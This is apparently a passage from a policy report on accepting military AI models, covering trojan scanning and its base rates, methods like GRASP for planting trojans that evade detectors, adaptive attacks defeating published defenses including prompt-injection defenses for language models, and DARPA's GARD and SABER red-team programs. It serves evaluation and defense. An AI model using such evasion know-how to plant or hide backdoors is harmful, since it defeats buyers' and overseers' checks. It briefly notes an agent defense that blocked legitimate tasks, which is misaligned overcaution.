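An attacker can also design a trojan to defeat a particular scan. One TrojAI team studied why trigger inversion works and found that trojaned models often respond steadily to small changes around a triggered input, which helps the search find the trigger. The team then developed GRASP, a way of planting trojans that removes this steadiness. GRASP trojans still worked when triggered but evaded detectors that relied on this kind of search. In principle, an attacker could also evade weight analysis by adjusting a trojaned model's weights to resemble those of clean models.

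A separate competition in 2022 tested trojans against detectors. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a paper describing the competition, argues that researchers need both more evasive trojans and better detectors to learn whether attack or defense has the advantage. In the track described on CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) page, entrants submitted networks containing trojans, the organizers ran several detectors on them, and the entries that were hardest to detect ranked highest.

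A military buyer would gain from the same exercise. Its specialists, knowing how the scanner works, could plant trojans in copies of a supplier's model and record how many the scanner missed. If the buyer publishes how its scanner works, an enemy can practice evading it in the same way.

### Trojans that nobody planted

Some clean models behave as if they had trojans. A model trained on pictures of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural trojans," because an enemy can exploit some of them just like planted ones. The drone's vision model might learn to associate a certain camouflage net with empty ground if most of the nets in its training images had nothing under them.

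Natural trojans cause many of the false alarms in trigger inversion. A tool called Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish them from planted triggers. It identifies the internal features the model uses to tell two classes apart, such as trucks and cars. If a candidate trigger changes mostly those same features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural, because a planted trigger should depend on something else. Adding this check improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 percent and another's by 25 percent.

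Attack success rate alone can't reliably separate backdoored object detectors from clean ones. Patches found in clean models can succeed more than half the time, and a scanner's approximate reconstruction of a real trigger may succeed only 50 to 70 percent of the time. ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each object.

If a small patch reliably hides trucks from a model, the army has good reason to refuse the model, whether or not anyone tampered with it. But that evidence alone doesn't justify accusing the supplier of sabotage, because the flaw may be a natural trojan, which arises without tampering. A contract that allows rejection only for deliberate tampering could therefore leave the army with a model it can't safely use. If the contract instead covered any small, repeatable trigger, the army wouldn't have to prove intent.

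### How often an alarm would be right

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how common trojans are. Suppose an army receives 1,000 models, 10 of which contain trojans, and its detector catches 90 percent of trojans and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. The detector will flag 9 of the 10 models with trojans and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Only about 15 percent of those 59 or so alarms will be correct.

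TrojAI's test sets were about half trojaned, which makes the same detector look much better.

| Trojaned models among 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | About 1 | 50 | 2% |

A buyer can't fill in this table from an AUC, because an AUC summarizes a detector's ranking over every possible threshold and the buyer has to choose one. ODSCAN's results allow a rough calculation. It averaged 94 percent accuracy on 594 object-detection models, of which 304 were clean. If it made errors at the same rate on clean and trojaned models, it would catch 9.4 of the army's 10 trojans and flag 59 clean models, so about 14 percent of its alarms would be right. The actual error rates may have differed between the two groups, and a stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more trojans.

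Detectors' probabilities need a similar correction. Suppose a detector was trained on a collection in which half the models have trojans, and it correctly gives one model a 90 percent chance of having a trojan. In that collection, models with this score are nine times as likely to be trojaned as clean. If only 1 percent of delivered models have trojans, a delivered model with the same score has about an 8 percent chance of having one. Many early TrojAI detectors weren't well calibrated even for the test collection, so their probabilities would be less reliable than those in this example.

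Nobody knows what share of military models contain hidden backdoors. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not currently appearing outside research, and that trials of TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks. Researchers have found models in a public repository that run malicious code on the user's computer, but those attacks didn't use hidden triggers. The low rate of known cases is only partly reassuring, because the detectors could have missed well-made backdoors, but it suggests that most alarms from a routine scan would be false.

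#### When a scan is still useful

A scan can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are wrong. In the example with 10 trojans, about 940 clean models and 1 trojaned model pass. A model that passes has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing a trojan, down from 1 percent before the scan. The army can also concentrate its specialists on the 59 flagged models instead of all 1,000.

One TrojAI team suggested using weight analysis for a quick first check and trigger inversion to examine the models it flags. If the second scan had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 trojans and wrongly confirm 2 or 3 of the 50 clean models, so about 77 percent of its alarms would be right. The army would miss about 2 trojans in all. In practice, the same unusual but clean model might cause false alarms in both scans, making the combination less effective.

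For most alarms from a single scan to be right, the army would need a much lower false-alarm rate. At 0.1 percent, the example would produce 9 correct alarms and about 1 false one. But a detector would have to clear about 3,000 clean models in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was below 0.1 percent. If half of the 12 language models in TrojAI's perfect round were clean, a detector that cleared all 6 could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 40 percent.

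### Repairing a suspect model

Rejecting a model may be expensive, especially if the army has no substitute. TrojAI therefore also tested mitigation, which tries to disable a trojan while preserving the model's normal performance. Some methods change the model's weights, while others remove suspicious features from an input or withhold an answer when the input appears to contain a trigger.

NIST scored mitigation with a measure called fidelity:

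Fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

Suppose treatment cuts the attack success rate of a trojan in the drone from 90 percent to 9 percent and lowers the drone's ordinary accuracy from 95 percent to 90 percent. The treatment has removed 90 percent of the attack's success and kept about 95 percent of the accuracy, and multiplying the two gives a fidelity of about 0.85. For a clean model, NIST set the attack-reduction term to 1, so the score depends only on the accuracy kept.

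In the image round, a simple method that removed weights scored 0.52 and left clean models only 51 percent accurate. SRI's best method corrected the model's internal signals as it processed each picture. The final report gives its score as both 0.94 and 0.97, and the attack still succeeded on 7 percent of triggered pictures. The team trained the method on 288 models, half of them with trojans, and gave it 300 clean pictures for reference. In a separate experiment, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the attack's success rate from 18 to 29 percent. An army treating an unfamiliar drone model would probably not have material as well matched as SRI's.

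Language models proved harder to repair. In a snapshot of that round's leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52, and attacks still succeeded 66 percent of the time. Another entry reduced attack success to about 40 percent, but the treated models scored only 25 percent on a general knowledge exam with four-choice questions, about the same as guessing. NIST's example entry still scored 0.45, although attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time. The way the formula treats clean models probably explains part of that score, so a buyer should look at attack success and normal accuracy separately.

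Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. Precautionary treatment of every delivered model would also make some clean models worse for no benefit.

### Using a scan in acquisition

Weight analysis requires the model's weights, and trigger inversion usually does too, so a supplier that offers only an online service could prevent both. BAIT's developers ran it on three closed language models through OpenAI's service, but most TrojAI methods were designed for testers who have the model itself. Manual 5000.101 already tells program managers to make trained models available to testers, and a contract could define this as providing the complete weights in a usable format.

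The buyer also needs reference models and would benefit from asking which public or commercial model the supplier started from, because weight analysis is much easier when testers can compare the delivered weights with the original. The supplier might also compress the drone's model to fit a small onboard computer. Compression can hide a trojan's traces or create similar ones, so testers should scan the exact version that will fly and compress their reference models in the same way.

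A weight scan won't cover every kind of tampering. TrojAI largely left out trojans built into a model's architecture, on the view that a buyer can find these by inspecting the network's definition. Someone still has to do that inspection and check the model's files for malicious code.

The program should scan the model again before each release, because retraining on poisoned flight pictures could add a trojan after delivery. If errors were independent, a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have a 46 percent chance of flagging a clean drone model at least once over a year of 12 retrainings. The program therefore needs a way to handle alarms without grounding the drones each time, such as returning to the previous version while specialists investigate.

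Detectors that succeed in laboratory competitions are also still some way from use as acceptance tests. Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's program manager, said the Alan Turing Institute in Britain had used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning models, according to the military communications association AFCEA. That is a research use, and it doesn't show that a defense program has accepted or rejected a model because of a scan. Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up an AI red team or certification body to test models before critical use, and combine this testing with checks on where data and models come from and with monitoring after deployment.

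Evidence from TrojAI supports withholding acceptance after an alarm while specialists look for a working trigger. A model rejected on the detector's score alone would usually be clean. If the specialists find a trigger, the army can demonstrate the fault to the supplier and reject the model. If they don't, the program could ask for training records, have the model retrained from trusted data, or formally accept the risk.

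## Measuring robustness to attack as a condition of acceptance

A vision model with no trojan in it can still miss a truck painted with the right pattern. To refuse such a model, an army needs a contract requirement that the model can fail, and "robust to adversarial attack" is too vague. If the model withstood one attack but not another, the supplier and the army could disagree about which result counted, and the contract wouldn't settle it.

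Official policy has the same gap. DoD Directive 3000.09, which the National Academies quote, has the operational test office judge whether autonomous weapons have met rigorous test standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action." The quoted passage sets no numerical minimum. Even when an ordinary accuracy test detects an attack, a program can reject the model for that reason only if the program's requirements state a minimum.

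### Four measurements

Clean accuracy is the simplest of the measurements a contract could use.

Clean accuracy = correct answers on unaltered inputs ÷ all inputs tested

Robust accuracy depends on what changes the attacker may make. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a successful change. For an input x with the right answer y, the attacker produces an altered input x′ that is close to x but makes the model answer something other than y. "Close" means that the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is at most a limit ε. For a digital image, ε might cap the change to any one pixel. For a painted pattern, the limit would be on its size, since the paint can be any color.

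Robust accuracy = inputs the model gets right under every allowed change ÷ all inputs tested

Testers cannot try every allowed change to an image, so they run a particular attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might have succeeded on some of those images, so the robust accuracy they report may be higher than the true figure but never lower.

Attack success rate = inputs right before the attack and wrong after it ÷ inputs right before the attack

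The reconnaissance drone found 95 of 100 vehicles in an ordinary test and 40 after testers added the pattern. If the pattern never helped the model find a vehicle, the attack success rate is 55 ÷ 95, or 58 percent. A tester who divided all 60 missed vehicles by 100 would report 60 percent. The difference is larger when a model performs poorly even without the attack. If it found only 60 vehicles before the attack and 40 after, the two methods would give 33 and 60 percent, so a contract has to specify the denominator.

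Certified accuracy replaces the attack with a mathematical proof.

Certified accuracy = inputs for which a proof guarantees the right answer under every allowed change ÷ all inputs tested

The proof may not cover some inputs that the model would in fact get right, so this figure errs on the low side. The true value lies between the two that testers can obtain:

Certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

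For a model that marks several objects in one picture, testers usually replace accuracy with average precision, which also penalizes false detections. *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the HEART software library's documentation, recommends average precision along with separate measures for objects that disappear from the model's output and objects that it falsely detects. A commander would want the separate figures because missing a truck and detecting one that isn't there lead to different mistakes.

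#### The attacker, the strength and the mission

These figures mean little without a description of the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes attackers who hold the model and can inspect its workings, attackers who can send it inputs and see its confidence scores, and attackers who see only its answers. The same drone could have a different robust accuracy against each.

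The figures also need a stated attack strength, because a supplier free to report a single result would choose the one from the weakest attack. The HEART library's documentation recommends reporting performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change to the input or the number of queries to the model. For example, the drone might find 90 vehicles when the pattern covers 2 percent of a truck's side, 70 at 5 percent and 40 at 10 percent.

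How much the loss matters depends on the mission. Suppose the drone has to discover whether a column of ten trucks is on a road, and each truck has a 60 percent chance of escaping detection. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten escape is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and a robust accuracy of 40 percent may be good enough. That assumption is optimistic, because ten trucks with the same paint might all escape together. If the drone has to find a single missile launcher with the same chance of escaping, it fails 60 percent of the time.

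The requirement should also include clean accuracy, because a system can resist attack by not doing its job. *APEX* (2026) describes a defense for AI agents and compares it with a competing product that rejected more actions when under attack. This made attacks succeed less often, but the product also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

### What 59 failed attacks prove

Suppose the contract requires a certain attack to succeed less than 5 percent of the time, and the attack fails in all 59 independent trials. If the true success rate were 5 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent, and any higher rate would make it even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 5 percent for that attack under those conditions. They need at least 59 trials because 0.95⁵⁸ is slightly above 5 percent.

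To show with 95 percent confidence that the attack success rate is below a limit p, testers must run at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) trials, or roughly 3 ÷ p, without a successful attack. A limit of 1 percent would take 299 trials. A computer can run that many on stored images in an afternoon, but test flights against real trucks could take months.

A rule that allows no successful attacks protects the buyer but can fail a supplier whose model meets the limit. A model that the attack defeats only 1 percent of the time, well below the 5 percent limit, would still fail 45 percent of such tests by chance. The parties can reduce that risk by paying for more trials and allowing a few successful attacks. Every row below gives the same 95 percent confidence that the attack's success rate is below 5 percent.

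| Successful attacks allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The trials must also be independent. Fifty-nine video frames from one pass over one truck are closer to one trial than to 59, because the light, angle and distance barely change. The contract should define a trial as a separate run, with conditions drawn from those the army expects to meet.

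#### Why the bound fails against an enemy who adapts

The calculation treats the attack as fixed, but an enemy can choose which attack to use. Suppose 1 in every 100 printable patterns reliably fools the drone's model and the other 99 do nothing. Testers who pick 59 patterns at random and try each once have a 55 percent chance of seeing none work. They would then report, correctly, that a randomly chosen pattern succeeds less than 5 percent of the time. An enemy with a captured drone could test 300 patterns on its model indoors and would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. If the enemy then painted that pattern on every truck, the attack would succeed almost every time in the field.

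A competent enemy would direct the search rather than try patterns at random. Projected gradient descent, the standard method Tramèr and colleagues describe, calculates which small change to the input most increases the model's error, makes that change, trims the result to stay within ε, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times. Testers who ran more trials with random patterns would tighten their bound but learn nothing about the pattern this search would produce.

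### Defenses that failed once attackers adapted

An adaptive attack is one tailored to defeat a particular defense. By 2020, nearly all newly published defenses for image models came with results from adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, studied each one's paper and code, and built a new attack for it. They circumvented all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended model. The earlier tests had often reused an attack designed for a different defense.

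One of the thirteen defenses shows how a model can pass a test without being robust. Its designers replaced a standard component of the network with one whose output jumps abruptly after tiny changes in the input. Projected gradient descent relies on smooth changes to choose each step, so it failed to find inputs that fool the model, even though they still existed. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attack using only the model's outputs can sometimes find these inputs when the usual gradient calculation can't.

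*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Peer review of a supplier's method is therefore weak evidence for accepting the supplier's product.

#### Patches on object detectors

The closest published evidence to the drone's case is a test of defenses against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that hide a person from an object detector. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defenses on 11 detectors, using 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 images, and then adapted attacks to the defenses. The table gives average precision, from 0 to 100, for some of the defenses, averaged over the detectors.

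| Defense | Against standard patches | Against adapted patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1 | Largely unaffected |
| LGS | 71.6 | Fairly easy to bypass |
| SAC | 60.9 | Easy to bypass |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | Less vulnerable than NutNet |

A contract that ranked bidders by their score on standard patches would have put NutNet first and DIFFender near the bottom. DIFFender resists adapted patches better because it processes each picture with some randomness, which makes the attacker's calculation harder. Zmask and Jedi, which also had mediocre scores on standard patches, resisted adapted ones fairly well. They look for properties that effective patches tend to have, so an attacker who removes those properties weakens the patch.

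PAD did well on both tests but took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a drone in flight. In a small trial with printed patches, it tended to mistake people for patches. Zheng and colleagues also found that the defense best at locating patches was not the best at restoring correct detections, so a supplier's claim to detect 99 percent of patches would not show the army whether its detector would work correctly under attack.

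#### Language models

The drone's ground station may use a language model to summarize reports, and defenses for these models have fared no better. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 of these defenses. Earlier tests of most of them had found attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

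Two of the defenses try to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the material it reads. One marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a fixed set of known attacks, the success rate was as low as 1 percent. An adapted search raised the rate above 95 percent for both, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second. Different defenses faced different benchmarks, so the results can't be used to rank them. But a near-zero success rate on the fixed set was almost no help in predicting how a defense would hold up against a determined attacker.

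Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, rather than how much effort that would take. DARPA, by contrast, complained in 2019 that attack research often unrealistically assumed unlimited resources. Acceptance tests need to limit the attacker's resources, since no supplier can promise to resist an attacker with infinite time. The limit should reflect the resources available to the enemy, and Nasr and colleagues are right that a defense that fails after a day of attack using a cluster of graphics processors offers little security against a state.

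#### Who chooses the attack

Even a small change in the choice of attack can change whether a system passes. *ARMOR++* (2026) reports two attacks on the same deepfake detector, which its developers had hardened by training it on altered images. A strong standard attack succeeded 6.1 percent of the time, while a new one succeeded 19.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 17.1 to 22.9). If a contract set the limit at 10 percent, the detector would pass when tested with the standard attack but fail with the new one. The new attack wasn't adapted to the hardened detector, so even 19.8 percent may understate the detector's vulnerability.

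Developers continue to report excellent results against adaptive attacks that they ran themselves. *WARD* (2026) claims that its filter for web-browsing agents has near-perfect recall, meaning that it caught almost every attack. *APEX* reports a success rate of zero for its adaptive attacks. Its developers disclosed that they left another attack out of the results because it added little pressure in their setting, and they cautioned that other attacks might do better. Both defenses may be good, but similar claims have turned out to be wrong before, so a buyer would need a separate team to repeat the tests.

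Adaptive attacks can be difficult to repeat. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that almost none of the adaptive attackers in the research literature can be rebuilt for a new language model, because their creators withhold the code for fear of misuse. The one openly available attacker rarely succeeded, even against older models. A test team that relied only on public tools could unknowingly pass a weak product.

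AI agents may eventually make adaptive testing cheaper. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for 51 working versions of real defenses and asked them to produce images that defeated each one. The best agent succeeded on 21 percent. Another managed 13 percent, although it broke 75 percent of a set of simplified teaching examples. The models behind these agents are now well out of date, so the figures probably understate what testers could automate today. The project also found that most published defenses are hard to run, as the team got the code to work for only 46 of the 211 papers that had made it public.

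### What a certificate can guarantee

A certified defense removes the need to agree on which attack to use, as long as the enemy stays within the assumptions of the proof. DetectorGuard was the first such defense against patches that hide objects from a detector. For each object it can certify, the proof covers every patch attack within the stated limits. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it lowers ordinary performance by less than 1 percent. A buyer would need to ask what share of objects the proof covers, since the guarantee does not extend to the rest.

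Certified defenses have strict limits. ObjectSeeker, a later design, requires its user to specify the number and size of patches a scene may contain, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. The certificate does not cover an enemy who uses two patches where it assumed one, or who throws a net over the whole truck.

Certified defenses also scored lower than an uncertified one when Zheng and colleagues tested them against an ordinary attack. With one patch in the scene and a common detector, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of about 69, compared with 87 for the uncertified NutNet and 32 with no defense. The comparison used a single attack that nobody had adapted to the defenses, so it favors those without a guarantee. Certified accuracy could still serve as a contractual minimum that stays valid when new attacks are invented, with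 separate tests for anything the proof doesn't cover.

### GARD's numerical goals and its tools

DARPA's solicitation *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) began a research program that measured robustness by comparing four accuracies: N, with no attack and no defense; P, under attack with no defense; B, under attack with a standard defense; and M, under attack with the new defense.

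Defense figure of merit = (M − P) ÷ (N − P)

Improvement over baseline = (M − P) ÷ (B − P)

The first formula gives the share of lost accuracy that the new defense recovers, and a perfect defense scores 1. The second compares this recovery with that of a standard defense. DARPA set goals for three phases over 48 months.

| Goal | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of merit | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
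| Improvement over baseline, images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Improvement over baseline, sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

For the drone, N is 95 and P is 40. If a standard defense raises accuracy under attack to 60 and a new one raises it to 82, the figure of merit is 42 ÷ 55, or 0.76, and the improvement is 42 ÷ 20, or 2.1. The new defense meets the phase 2 goals. But it could never meet the phase 3 goals, because even a perfect recovery to 95 would give an improvement of only 2.75. The improvement depends partly on how weak the standard defense is, so a new defense can reach 3 only if the standard one recovers less than about a third of the lost accuracy, and 100 only if it recovers less than about 1 percent.

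The choice of attack also affects the score. DARPA warned that a simpler measure, N − M, "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense." The figure of merit has a similar weakness. If a weak attack lowers accuracy only from 95 to 90 and the defense restores it to 94, the score is 0.8, better than in the example above. DARPA also wanted the targets to fall "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples of inputs. A supplier could read that as requiring nine in ten samples to reach the target, or only the best one in ten.

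DARPA took precautions that would suit an acceptance test. The teams that built defenses could not also build the testbed, and a government evaluator devised the scenarios. DARPA weighed the numerical goals against other measures, including the attacker's access, the number of queries, computing time and energy use, so meeting or missing a goal was not decisive by itself. It also restricted the program to published attacks and excluded military systems and data. GARD is therefore a public example of numerical robustness targets, but ones set for research teams, not for a supplier delivering a weapon. An acquisition program would put its thresholds in its contract or test master plan, and under Manual 5000.101 each program chooses its own metrics.

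GARD's tools may outlast its targets. Its testbed, Armory, runs defenses through repeatable scenarios that users can alter. DARPA (2021) explained that Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing library that covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and attempts to infer facts about training data. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), now the Super Intelligence Office. In ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek said that the tools were open source and that the department could customize them.

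### The model-test framework and its software

In May 2024, CDAO (2024) announced a set of frameworks for testing AI at different levels. Its briefing *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines them. Model testing evaluates a model and its data on measures that reflect the constraints of the system and mission. Systems integration testing covers the model's security and reliability inside the larger system. A third framework tests whether the system helps people understand a situation and make decisions. Operational testing puts the whole capability through representative missions against realistic adversaries.

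A robustness requirement for the drone would draw on several of these. Model testing measures the pattern's attack success rate, and tests with people measure the share of trucks that the soldier also misses. If the contract mentions only the attack success rate, the army could reject a model whose failures a crew would easily catch, or accept one that fails rarely but always on the most important vehicles.

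The briefing also describes ready-made code and guides for common test tasks, and it names the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), the office's program for shared test software. Shared software lets two acquisition programs run the same attack with the same settings, which makes their scores comparable. But if a test uses only what is in the shared library, every supplier can see the test material in advance.

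### Whether a contract should set a number

The argument for a threshold is mostly practical. Without one, each bidder can choose its own test. Zheng and colleagues found that studies of patch defenses couldn't be compared fairly because they had used different settings, attacks and patch positions. A threshold also gives the government grounds to withhold payment. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) argued in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* that the Defense Department needed a sound and methodical way to evaluate models before fielding them. It's hard to see how such a method could govern acceptance without a stated minimum.

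The argument against making robustness a condition of acceptance is that suppliers will tune their models to the test, and studies of adapted attacks strongly support this objection. Results from a few test points are also hard to generalize, and the Department of Defense adds in its 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems that frequent updates make this harder. A model's score on pictures of trucks may therefore be a poor guide to whether a crew using it will find a real column of trucks.

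Tuning a defense on many known attacks can help it against unfamiliar ones, but the benefit is uneven. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defenses on their large collection of patches and tested them on two kinds they had left out. On one of these, SAC's average precision rose from 4 to 71, while that of another defense, Adyolo, rose only from 18 to 22. Neither left-out kind was designed to beat the retrained defenses.

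The evidence favors a threshold that limits the attacker's resources but leaves the choice of attack open. The requirement for the drone might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | The model finds at least 93 of 100 vehicles, with a cap on false detections |
| Attacker | An independent team with a copy of the model, 30 days and a fixed computing budget |
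| Strength | A printed pattern covering up to 10 percent of the truck's visible side |
| Attacks | A published set that the supplier can practice on, and anything else the team devises within the limits |
| Score | The most effective attack succeeds on less than 20 percent of vehicles, with 95 percent confidence |
| Mission | The crew reports the column within ten minutes in at least nine runs out of ten |

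The supplier can't complain that an unfamiliar pattern was unfair, because the contract states the limits and the team stayed within them. The team should search for its best pattern on one set of vehicles and measure that pattern's success on another. If it tries 100 patterns and reports the highest score from the same images, some of that score will be due to luck.

This design costs more than running a standard library, and the result depends on the team's skill, so comparing two suppliers would be fair only if the same team attacked both with the same budget. The result also goes out of date. The National Academies expect attacks on AI to evolve quickly, as network attacks did in the early 2000s, and want red teams to share their findings with the testers. The contract would need to let the army repeat the search after each retraining, and to specify who pays for the repair if a new pattern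 gets through.

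## Field exercises against battlefield AI

An army that has written a robustness threshold into a contract still needs to know whether an attack such as the painted pattern would work outdoors against a moving drone and its crew. Adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings," according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a March 2025 briefing for companies interested in a new DARPA program (Bastian, 2025). Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages the program.

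His statement still seems to hold for attacks that specialists compute against a particular model and then carry out, without inside access, on a working military system. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public account of such an attack. His statement seems not to hold for simpler deception. Marines had already evaded a DARPA sensor with a cardboard box, and Australian scientists had attacked American and British robotic vehicles in 2023, although the public evidence for both events is thin.

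### Between the picture and the battlefield

Tests on aerial images suggest that patches could hide military equipment but could also give it away. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), researchers from the Dutch institute TNO and the Dutch defense ministry found that a patch covering a small part of a large object, such as an aircraft, could stop a detector from finding the whole object. They called patches a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) tested 24 patches meant to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans. Most greatly reduced detection of the vehicles, but most were also easier to detect than the vehicles. A drone crew could therefore run a second detector that looks for patches. Two black-and-white designs largely escaped the study's patch detector because they looked so different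 from the patches it was trained on, so an enemy could respond with new designs.

Neither result settles what would happen in the field. DARPA's solicitation for the new program, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), lists conditions that could weaken a patch, including weather, glare, changing light, and shifts in distance and angle as the sensor and target move.

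Other sensors can help the defender too. Suppose the pattern makes the drone's ordinary camera miss 60 of 100 trucks, and a thermal camera would miss 20. If the drone reports anything that either camera detects, and the two cameras' errors are unrelated, it would miss only 12. But the errors may well be related, because a net can hide a truck's heat as well as its shape.

DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what these attacks could achieve, and considers it an open question whether they reach it in practice. The upper bound is reasonable for a single attack, but combined attacks could do more harm than any one of them did in the laboratory. For example, the soldier at the ground station might notice a truck that the model missed, but not if jamming had cut the video link.

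### How SABER is meant to work

SABER is a 24-month program to build a red team that can attack AI in realistic conditions. DARPA announced it on 29 January 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). The program targets ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER* page.

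Three groups take part. Research contractors develop attack tools, and one contractor combines them into a shared toolkit. Other companies and research teams, the "blue teams," supply the systems under attack. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and federally funded research centers, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the results. The research contractors and the government team form the red team.

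After four months of preparation, the program holds two nine-month exercises, called SABER-OpX. Each exercise has four one-week experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first experiment uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline. The program's last two months are for writing up methods and handing over the toolkit.

| | SABER-OpX 1 | SABER-OpX 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program months | 5–13 | 14–22 |
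| System under attack | Autonomous ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | Optical and thermal |
| System's task | Cross rough terrain to a destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make more missions fail |
| Planned location | Seattle area | West Point, New York |

The ground vehicle may come from RACER, DARPA's program for fast off-road driving. One bidder's question assumed so, and DARPA's reply didn't correct it. DARPA reported that RACER had its eighth and final experiment at the Army's National Training Center in California, so its vehicles would be a fairly mature target for SABER.

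#### Combining four kinds of attack

Bastian told bidders that nobody had yet combined physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare attacks into the attack sequences a red team would need. Physical attacks change what a sensor sees. Adversarial-AI methods help attackers choose a change that the model will misinterpret. Cyber attacks can steal the model, alter it or corrupt the data for its next retraining. Electronic warfare can disrupt the sensors or the links between parts of the system.

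These methods can depend on one another. Suppose attackers have a 30 percent chance of stealing the drone's model, a pattern designed with the stolen model has a 50 percent chance of working outdoors, and the soldier then has a 40 percent chance of overlooking the truck. The whole sequence would succeed 6 percent of the time. A laboratory test that assumes attackers already have the model measures only the second step.

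In the second exercise, the drone's AI is meant to finish the mission if jamming cuts off the human operator. An enemy who jams the link may therefore remove the person most likely to notice a mistake by the AI, and can then attack the AI.

The solicitation gives the red team no passwords, hidden entry points or model weights in advance. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) promises experiments at several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to "hidden-box," in which the attackers presumably can't even send it queries. Comparing results across these levels would be valuable because if an attack fails outdoors even with full knowledge of the model, the army has less reason to fear that an enemy will do better with a captured drone.

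#### What SABER leaves out

SABER focuses on discriminative models, which interpret data such as camera images. The published answers exclude language models and other generative AI, as Manual 5000.101 does.

The red team also has to attack the AI or the data and equipment that support it. It may use a network intrusion to change the model's inputs, but not to take direct control of a vehicle's steering. This restriction helps DARPA isolate the risk that comes from the AI. But commanders won't learn from SABER whether an ordinary cyber attack would stop the vehicle more easily, which matters if the National Academies are right that conventional threats often outweigh AI-specific ones.

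The program also excludes work on defenses, although the red team will give feedback to the blue teams. DARPA plans to test poisoned data pipelines but doesn't promise that a blue team will retrain its model on data the attackers have corrupted. That uncertainty is realistic, because an enemy who plants misleading scenes can't be sure they will end up in a training set.

#### How DARPA scores the red team

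SABER's main measure is AI red team effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without it. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add to 1. A quick, cheap and damaging attack scores well. DARPA wants the score to exceed the baseline by 10 percent in the third month of each exercise, 20 percent in the sixth and 40 percent in the ninth.

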